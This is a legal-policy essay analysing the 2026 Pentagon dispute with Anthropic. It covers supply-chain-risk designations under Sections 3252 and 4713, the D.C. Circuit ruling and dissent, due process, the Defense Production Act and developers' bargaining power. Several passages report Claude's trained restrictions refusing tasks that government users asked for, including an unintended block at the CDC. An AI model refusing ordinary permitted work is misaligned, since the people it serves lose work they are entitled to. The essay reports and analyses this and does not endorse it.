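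Trump's order and Hegseth's ban are too broad to be upheld, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. Worries about battlefield software don't plausibly explain why the Office of Personnel Management had to stop using Claude within hours. The designation depends more on whether the Pentagon had a real risk to manage, and the D.C. Circuit later found "ample support" for one under Section 4713. A judge who weighed each measure separately might therefore strike down the order and the ban but uphold the designation. That would be a fairly natural way to apply *Umbehr*, under which courts defer most to the government when it is deciding what to use in its own operations.

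### The orders against law firms

Hegseth's ban had a recent precedent. In March and April 2025 President Trump signed orders against several large law firms, including Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In the orders he criticised the firms' clients, former lawyers and diversity programmes. He limited the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, and told agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms and to end, as far as the law allowed, contracts on which a firm had worked.

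The contract provisions put more pressure on the law firms' clients than on the firms themselves. For example, a manufacturer with military contracts that had used Perkins Coie for a patent dispute unrelated to the government had to report the relationship and decide whether keeping the firm was worth the risk. Hegseth's ban on Anthropic went beyond disclosure by telling contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company.

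The four firms sued, and four federal judges in Washington, appointed by presidents of both parties, ruled for them in 2025. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell found that the order retaliated against the firm for its speech and associations and denied it due process. The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 it told the court it was dropping the appeals, then reversed itself the next day.

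The law-firm orders closely resemble Hegseth's ban but are a poor match for the designations. A contractor's choice of patent lawyer does not affect the aircraft it builds, and neither does its use of Claude to answer customers' emails. But a contractor can also build Claude into software that the Pentagon runs. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in what that software does, while the government had no comparable interest in the law firms.

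Paul Weiss and eight other firms reached agreements with the White House instead of suing, promising free legal work worth close to $1 billion in total. Most did so before any order had been issued against them. Pressure through customers can work even if it would fail in court, because a firm may lose its clients long before it wins its case. WilmerHale, which sued, now represents Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

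In *Vullo*, the case about the New York official and the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish views the officials dislike. This rule applies to cities and states as well as the federal government, so Birch, the hypothetical developer that campaigned against the police, would have a second ground for challenging the letters warning other suppliers not to work with it.

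### Section 3252 and the word "adversary"

The two designation statutes fall between ordinary purchasing and these attempts to isolate a company. Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, when senators worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions identify the threats as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

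Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". Judge Lin disagreed because she read the statute as covering covert acts, and Anthropic had openly stated its terms and refused to change them. She wrote that many suppliers could hide something in an update, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

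The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees, and they discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation in 2025, but nobody had changed the regulation. He finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

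These errors would be easy to avoid next time. A careful Secretary could ask the right official for the assessment, spend a month on it and write two pages on the alternatives. But he would still have to show that a developer that openly disagrees with the government is an adversary, so Judge Lin's reading of "adversary" is the part of her Section 3252 ruling that would most protect developers in future.

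### Section 4713 and "any person"

Congress wrote Section 4713 more broadly in 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. The heads of agencies outside the Pentagon could use it too. It allows an agency to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency.

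Judge Katsas's majority in the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic fell within these words. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority wrote that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. On this reading, a developer that shapes a product to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product and denying its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference.

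There is a good argument that the 2018 statute covers developers who aren't adversaries. Congress wrote "any person" when an existing statute already said "adversary", so it presumably meant to cover more people. A commander whose software won't perform an urgent task also faces the same problem whether the developer acted from malice or conscience.

The word "manipulate" fits the facts less well, since the Pentagon wanted two contract terms removed and Anthropic insisted on keeping them. To apply the word anyway, the majority relied on the possibility that Anthropic would train the same limits into later versions, so the finding of risk it upheld was mostly about what the company might do next.

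Section 4713, like Section 3252, requires the agency to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin had faulted the Pentagon for not considering any. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each contractor might use Claude. The two statutes word this requirement almost identically, so the courts' disagreement here comes from how much each deferred to Hegseth.

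### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson had shown her view at the hearing in May, when she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she also said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company. Her dissent in September argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 4713. (The case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly says that she thought it did.)

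Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list this way. If a hospital sign forbids "shouting, fighting or otherwise disturbing patients", nobody thinks it applies to a nurse who wakes a patient to give him a pill. In Section 4713, "manipulate" follows sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Henderson concluded that it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

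Henderson's reading better explains why Congress would attach such a drastic remedy to the statute. An agency does not need emergency powers to deal with a supplier who tells it in advance exactly what the product may not be used for, since it can buy something else. The grammar does give the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of one item on the list but not in front of "manipulate".

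Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement could also be designated if it refuses the Secretary's demands. The majority's reasoning gives that warning some force, because every developer shapes its models through training. At the hearing, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which is just as true of the replacement's. In the California case, the government had conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

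Suppose the new supplier signs an "all lawful uses" term and a year later refuses to remove its model's safeguards against helping to design biological weapons, which the Pentagon says are blocking legitimate defensive research. On the majority's reading, those safeguards are a manipulation that denies a function. The Secretary would still have to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary for national security. A court could review that finding, but one that deferred as much as this one did would be unlikely to overturn it. Anthropic likewise argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

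The government could argue that the fear is exaggerated, because a Secretary who designated every difficult supplier would soon run out of suppliers. The fear probably is exaggerated for the largest developers, and the Pentagon's dealings over Mythos suggest that it is reluctant to lose access to the best models. A small company whose product has several substitutes has less protection.

### How both rulings can stand

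Because the two courts reviewed different measures, officials can obey both judgments.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may choose whether to use Claude because Judge Lin blocked them from carrying out Trump's order. Contractors may use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon. The end of the Section 3252 designation makes little difference to Anthropic's military sales while the broader designation remains, but it removes an official finding that the company is an adversary.

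Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome after the September ruling, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This is sensible advice for a company with a large Pentagon contract and a small Claude subscription, because separating military from civilian use costs money and a mistake could lose the company the contract. A lawful exclusion from one customer's systems can therefore have some of the effect of the unlawful ban on unrelated dealings, even if no one orders contractors to end those dealings.

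The rulings are harder to reconcile on questions that did not depend on the statutes, such as whether speech had caused the exclusion and whether the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic's side before acting.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states and cities. Companies count as persons for this purpose. A supplier that merely hopes for another contract has no property right in it, so a government can usually decline to award it without a hearing.

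An exception applies when officials damage a company's name and take away a legal right at the same time, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. She was entitled to notice and a hearing first because she had lost the right to buy alcohol like anyone else. The Supreme Court later explained that the insult alone would not have been enough. A company can also be entitled to notice and a hearing without losing a particular right if the stigma shuts it out of its trade altogether.

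The most important recent application involves Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help some cars detect their surroundings. In 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for Pentagon contracts and some other federal business. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a different D.C. Circuit panel from the one in Anthropic's case held on 18 August that the label and the ineligibility together triggered due process protections. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost.

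The Pentagon should therefore have told Hesai what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final. The government cited national security as its reason for not doing so, but the judges wanted a "particularized" reason why notice would do harm in this case. The Pentagon suggested that a warned company might hide its ties to the Chinese state by moving assets into new entities. This did not persuade the judges, partly because Hesai had already been on the list and knew of the Pentagon's interest. They also refused to call the error harmless, because without a proper procedure they could not presume that Hesai's response would have changed nothing.

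Nine days later Judge Lin applied *Hesai* to Anthropic. Hegseth had labelled the company a national-security risk, and the measures had taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that its reputation had not suffered, but she gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. She also found that a hearing could have made a difference. Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the belief that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, which the company could have quickly corrected.

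She also saw no urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install each new Claude model, so if it feared future versions, it had plenty of time to write to Anthropic first. The government noted that Section 3252 allows it to withhold sensitive information, but it had already filed its whole record on the public docket.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in September. Section 4713 requires notice before a designation, but lets an agency delay that notice for an urgent national-security reason. Anthropic argued that the urgency was not real. The majority said any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. On the constitutional claim, it held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to wait until after the designation to give the company a chance to respond.

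This can be partly reconciled with *Hesai*. Anthropic eventually saw the evidence and answered it, so the majority had some reason to think that an earlier reply would also have failed. But the usual reason for holding a hearing first is that officials find it easier to change their minds before they have committed themselves. Hegseth had told the public on 27 February that his decision was final, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done in February if he had still been undecided.

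The urgency is also doubtful. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it in the meantime. It may have needed to stop new installations immediately, particularly during military operations, but it could have done so without a formal designation. Hegseth also gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum on 24 February, and he could have included a summary of the evidence.

This may be the argument in Anthropic's rehearing petition best suited to the full court. In the petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's decision conflicts with the circuit's own precedents and, according to Bot Mutiny, accuses the Secretary of skipping the notice that Congress required. Appeals courts sometimes rehear a case to settle a conflict between their own panels, and the judges could resolve this one without ruling on Hegseth's motives or the meaning of "manipulate".

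Due process could also help Alder, the hypothetical developer with no retaliation claim. If the city publicly called Alder a security risk and barred it from all city work for five years, Alder could demand notice and a hearing, even though it had never criticised anyone. Its claim would be much weaker if the city imposed the same ban quietly and accused it of nothing, because there would be no stigma.

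Winning would not necessarily get Alder its eligibility back. In *Hesai*, the judges sent the matter back to the Pentagon to follow the right procedure and left the designation in place in the meantime. Judge Lin set aside Anthropic's Section 3252 designation because it was wrong in substance as well. A hearing helps a developer most when officials have made a factual mistake, and much less when they understand the product and object only to the company's terms.

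### Forcing an unwilling developer to sell

The harshest measure in the table, using the Defense Production Act, would have kept Anthropic as a supplier. The Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. This is regulatory power, because an ordinary customer cannot have a seller jailed for refusing an order.

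Hegseth never used the Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The Act is ordinarily used to put the Pentagon at the front of the queue for an existing product. An order to hand over that product without the company's usual contract terms would be easier to challenge. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms because they had been in every version of its Pentagon policy. The government could have replied that the terms for Claude Gov were negotiable, as Anthropic showed by giving up most of them, and that the executive branch can change its own regulations.

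An order that only removed the two clauses would probably have survived a First Amendment challenge. If refusing a use is conduct, as the government maintains, Congress can regulate it, as it could with the universities that shut out military recruiters. An order to retrain Claude would have been riskier for the government, because Anthropic could not have declined the work and would have had a stronger argument under *303 Creative*, the wedding-website case.

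Judge Lin used the threat to invoke the Act mainly as evidence. Invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which she thought inconsistent with a real belief that the company was a danger. A government can sometimes hold both views, as when it forces a factory to keep making shells because it needs them and does not trust the owner to keep supplying them. But the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its next model. Forcing an angry developer to keep supplying models would make that more likely, and it is hard to see why an official who took the danger seriously would have suggested it.

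## How much bargaining power the law leaves developers

A developer that sues the government and wins does not get its contract back. Even the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. A developer in Anthropic's position can win protection from punishment and the chance to compete for the next contract. Whether it can also keep its usage restrictions depends mostly on how much the government wants its model and what its rivals have agreed to.

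### What a court can order

The government argued in August that if Judge Lin set aside Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation, she did not need to issue a permanent injunction. She disagreed, because setting them aside would leave Trump's order untouched and agencies free to carry it out again. Trump was not a party to the case, so the injunction binds the agencies but not him. The government's conduct made an injunction easier to justify, because at the March hearing its lawyer said that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but declined to agree to an order against it because the Pentagon was still assessing the situation.

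Courts are unlikely to award Anthropic the money it lost. The federal government has not consented to damages suits for First Amendment violations, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation. Cities and counties lack this immunity, so Umbehr could sue Wabaunsee County for damages. Alder and Birch, the hypothetical developers that sell to a city police department, would have a better remedy than Anthropic if they could prove the same violation.

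A developer that keeps a restriction in its contract has only weak means of enforcing it. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the developer to keep performing while the two sides argue about a breach. The developer can usually recover money afterward, but it would be hard to put a price on what it loses when the police use its model to track protesters. The restriction is still worth something, because officials generally try to avoid breaking contracts and a whistleblower can point to a written promise.

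### What Anthropic stood to lose

Much of the damage came before any court could act. Anthropic said customers delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars within days of the announcements, and some cancelled contracts. Large law firms told government contractors to audit their use of Claude and prepare alternatives. Small software companies told Judge Lin they did not know whether they could still use open-source libraries that might contain code written by Claude.

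Anthropic had expected annual revenue of several hundred million dollars from its public-sector business in 2026, but it said the full set of measures would reduce its revenue that year by several billion. The difference suggests that most of the threatened loss came from private companies afraid to deal with Anthropic. If so, the measures that courts can restrain cost Anthropic much more than the loss of government customers, which courts cannot prevent. A start-up that sells mainly to police departments would be in the opposite position, since a lawful decision not to renew its contracts could ruin it.

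The government replied that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen, and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed this to the March injunction. The injunction can only be part of the explanation, because the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. MeriTalk described the designation in April as blocking the use of Anthropic's models on defence contracts, which is much narrower than Hegseth's ban. The higher valuation is some evidence that Anthropic could withstand the designation, but it is weak evidence of how the full set of measures would have affected the company.

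The March injunction did not end the uncertainty either. Bordelon reported in *Despite Anthropic winning a ruling against the DOD in California* that several lawyers and lobbyists expected it to do little to ease doubts about the company while the other designation remained in place.

### What other developers signed

Anthropic's refusal carried less weight because the Pentagon could turn to other developers. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal.

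OpenAI's agreement, parts of which it published, allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a term that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The weapons clause gives OpenAI little that the law did not already provide. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI said its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, which would be a real gain if a court agreed. The surveillance clause seems more useful because it also covers personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers, often without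 needing a warrant. But the word "intentionally" leaves out one of Anthropic's worries, that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said that the Pentagon would reach its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI would run its own safety systems, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in the internal memo that later leaked. Even if he was right, the arrangement gave OpenAI a more direct way to interfere than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not reach a deployed model at all. Michael's memorandum had cited such access as a reason to exclude Anthropic. The Pentagon might reply that it trusted OpenAI because OpenAI had accepted its terms, but that would mean it really objected to Anthropic's terms, not its access.

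In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group that included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

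Versions of Anthropic's two limits survived in its rivals' contracts, as restatements of existing law or as statements of what a product is for. None of the published or reported wording clearly lets the developer forbid something the law allows, and the Pentagon seems to have been trying to keep developers from having that power. Anthropic had offered contract language disclaiming any say over the government's missions, so it was apparently willing to give up a veto in the sense of the Google clause, but not its two flat prohibitions.

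These contracts could also be evidence of retaliation, as a quiet renewal of Alder's contract would be for Birch. Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI within days of rejecting one from Anthropic. The government could reasonably answer that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" term and Anthropic did not. The comparison more strongly undermines the claim that a written limit on surveillance was an intolerable danger to military operations.

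### A model the government wants

Anthropic regained some bargaining power in April, when it had a model, Mythos, that its rivals could not immediately match. Before releasing Mythos outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model's cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing rules to let agencies use it. NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's order, started deploying Mythos.

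These talks show that officials will work around a political quarrel to get a model they need, but not that Anthropic could set its own terms. The company committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no charge to its national-security customers, which a seller with the upper hand would not usually do. Nothing in the court record suggests that the government accepted Anthropic's two limits in return. Defensive cybersecurity is also an easy subject to agree on, since neither limit prevents finding and fixing software flaws.

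A developer's lead over its rivals is short-lived, because they release new models every few months. It can also work against the developer. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act because he regarded Claude as too valuable to lose, and a developer with no close competitor is the most likely target of an order to supply the government.

The government can also act against a developer without buying from it. The Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's models, and Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic among American developers. Some observers suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Just Security urged the department to say what the threat was and how Anthropic could remove it. In principle, the First Amendment restricts the government more when it regulates, as it did here, than when it buys. But a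 developer would struggle to prove retaliation, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review and officials can usually give a security reason without explaining it in public.

### Support from the industry

Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), filed briefs supporting Anthropic before both Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit. They told Judge Lin that the measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among their members, and she quoted them when she found that the measures would deter other companies from speaking. After the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the decision "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*).

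The associations were defending ordinary purchasing procedures, and this did not oblige their members to refuse an "all lawful uses" term. Some of those members gain when the Pentagon drops a competitor. Microsoft, which offers Claude to its own customers, filed a brief for Anthropic in California, but no rival developer filed one in its own name in the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit recorded that employees of OpenAI and Google filed there "in their personal capacities".

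In 2018, after thousands of Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew its contract. But other companies took over the work, and Google signed the classified agreement eight years later. If one developer refuses, the Pentagon loses a supplier, but it would have to change its terms only if several of the best developers refused together and kept refusing. Those developers would need legal advice first, because antitrust law limits agreements among competitors on terms of sale.

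### Civilian contracts

Hegseth's January memorandum applies only to the Pentagon, but in March 2026, days after the designations, the General Services Administration proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Its draft clause, for AI sold through its main purchasing catalogue, would require the vendor to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would prohibit the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

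As drafted, the clause combines two of the demands that Alder's police department might make, that Alder drop its usage restriction and that it supply a retrained model. The second would be difficult for a company that sells the same model to everyone, because a refusal trained into the commercial version could put the company in breach. The clause would also cover many more buyers than the Pentagon's rule. State and local governments can buy information technology from the same catalogue, so if a vendor prepared an unrestricted version for federal agencies, a city police department might ask for it too.

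A developer would have little basis for a constitutional challenge to the licensing part of such a clause, which concerns only the government's own use and applies to every vendor. The part about refusals raises a compelled-speech question, but a developer's claim is weaker because it can avoid the requirement by staying out of the catalogue. Vendors are more likely to get the clause changed by persuading the agency that special versions cost too much, an argument that does not depend on anyone's view of surveillance.

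### Congress and the states

If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, an "all lawful uses" term would no longer permit it, and developers would not need a usage restriction to prevent it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, require human authorisation, with some exceptions, before autonomous weapons kill, and forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

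People on both sides of the Pentagon dispute could support a statute of this kind because elected officials would make the decision. A statute also binds the Pentagon whichever developer it buys from, while Anthropic's contract protected nobody once the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. However, a developer can adopt a contract term immediately and adjust it as models improve.

Congress usually sets limits on the military through the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. Earlier versions dealt with autonomous weapons cautiously. One requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on the subject, but gives lawmakers no power to veto the change. Congress could also do the opposite and require "all lawful uses" terms by statute. Under the reasoning of *Perkins*, such a statute would be another instruction from Congress to the government's own purchasing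 agents.

States can use their purchasing power to demand safeguards. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain how they guard against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told state officials to review federal supply chain risk designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company if it thought a designation improper. In December 2025, President Trump called for federal legislation that would override many state AI laws but exempt the states' own purchasing.

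Governments' freedom to choose what they buy lets the Pentagon reject usage restrictions and also lets California require them. A developer that dislikes safeguards has no better constitutional objection to Newsom's order than Anthropic has to the January memorandum. The same limit applies to both governments. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of federal labour law from state contracts, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct rather than to get better goods. California can probably require safeguards in the AI it buys, but a refusal to buy from any developer that had signed an "all lawful uses" contract with the Pentagon would be much harder to defend in court.

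State rules could strengthen a developer's position in negotiations with the federal government if enough states required the same safeguards. The developer could then truthfully say that it would lose other customers if it removed a safeguard from its main model. But large developers already make separate government versions, so this argument is most useful to smaller companies that can afford to maintain only one model. Local governments can act more directly. If a city council forbids its police to use AI to track protesters, the ordinance imposes the restriction that Alder could not keep in its contract, and it covers Alder's competitors as well.

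### Limits trained into the model

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it risky for a developer that cannot keep a contractual limit to train the same limit into its model instead, because the majority counted trained restrictions as part of the risk. The majority described both refusals that few people would object to, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and training in broader values, including respect for privacy and political freedom.

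The majority reasoned that the refusals, together with the argument over a military operation, had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would do what it needed. It did not say that any single refusal justified the designation. But on its reading of Section 4713, a developer's good intentions are no defence. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

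Developers can write limits into the contract or train them into the model, and both have drawbacks. A customer can read a contractual limit before signing, but in Anthropic's case the limit could not physically stop the military from doing anything. A trained limit is more effective because it works without anyone's cooperation, but on the majority's reading it carries greater legal risk. It may also block tasks that nobody meant to forbid, as happened at the CDC.

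A developer also cannot remove the risk by proving that its current model is harmless, because that proof would not cover future models. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer faced questions about models the company had not yet built. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

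A developer could probably protect itself somewhat by giving the agency a written list of what its model refuses and why, letting the agency test each new version, and agreeing on a procedure for fixing unwanted refusals. An agency that accepted the list would have difficulty later describing the same refusals as manipulation, or finding, as Section 4713 requires, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic already had some of these practices, including outside testing before each deployment, and they did not protect it. They might do more for a developer still on good terms with its government customers, and a court less deferential than the D.C. Circuit panel might give them more weight.

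### Government moves and their likely results

The table assumes a developer that wants to keep a usage restriction and sells to other customers besides the government.

| Government move | Legal protection | Likely practical result |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from a competitor instead | None, unless the developer's speech caused the decision | The developer loses the sale |
| Requires "all lawful uses" from every AI vendor | Almost none | Limits survive mainly as restatements of existing law |
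| Demands a retrained model for its own use | An untested compelled-speech claim, weak while the developer can decline | Large developers supply a separate government version; smaller ones may withdraw |
| Demands that the developer drop the restriction for all customers or stop its advocacy | A good claim under *AOSI* | A court would probably block the demand, but the agency may find another lawful reason not to renew |
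| Drops a developer that has both refused a term and criticised the government | The retaliation rule, but the government wins if the refusal alone would have led to the same result | Hard to win without written evidence of motive |
| Designates the developer a supply chain risk | Strong under Section 3252 in Judge Lin's reading; weak under Section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's | Military work stops for months or years while the case continues |
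| Orders contractors to stop all dealings with the developer | Strong, since no statute authorises it | A quick injunction, though some customers leave before it and do not return |
| Restricts exports of the developer's models | The First Amendment in principle, with little ordinary judicial review | The developer negotiates with the Commerce Department |
| Orders the developer to supply without its restriction | Untested; the developer can rely on its usual terms of sale | The developer keeps the customer but loses the choice |
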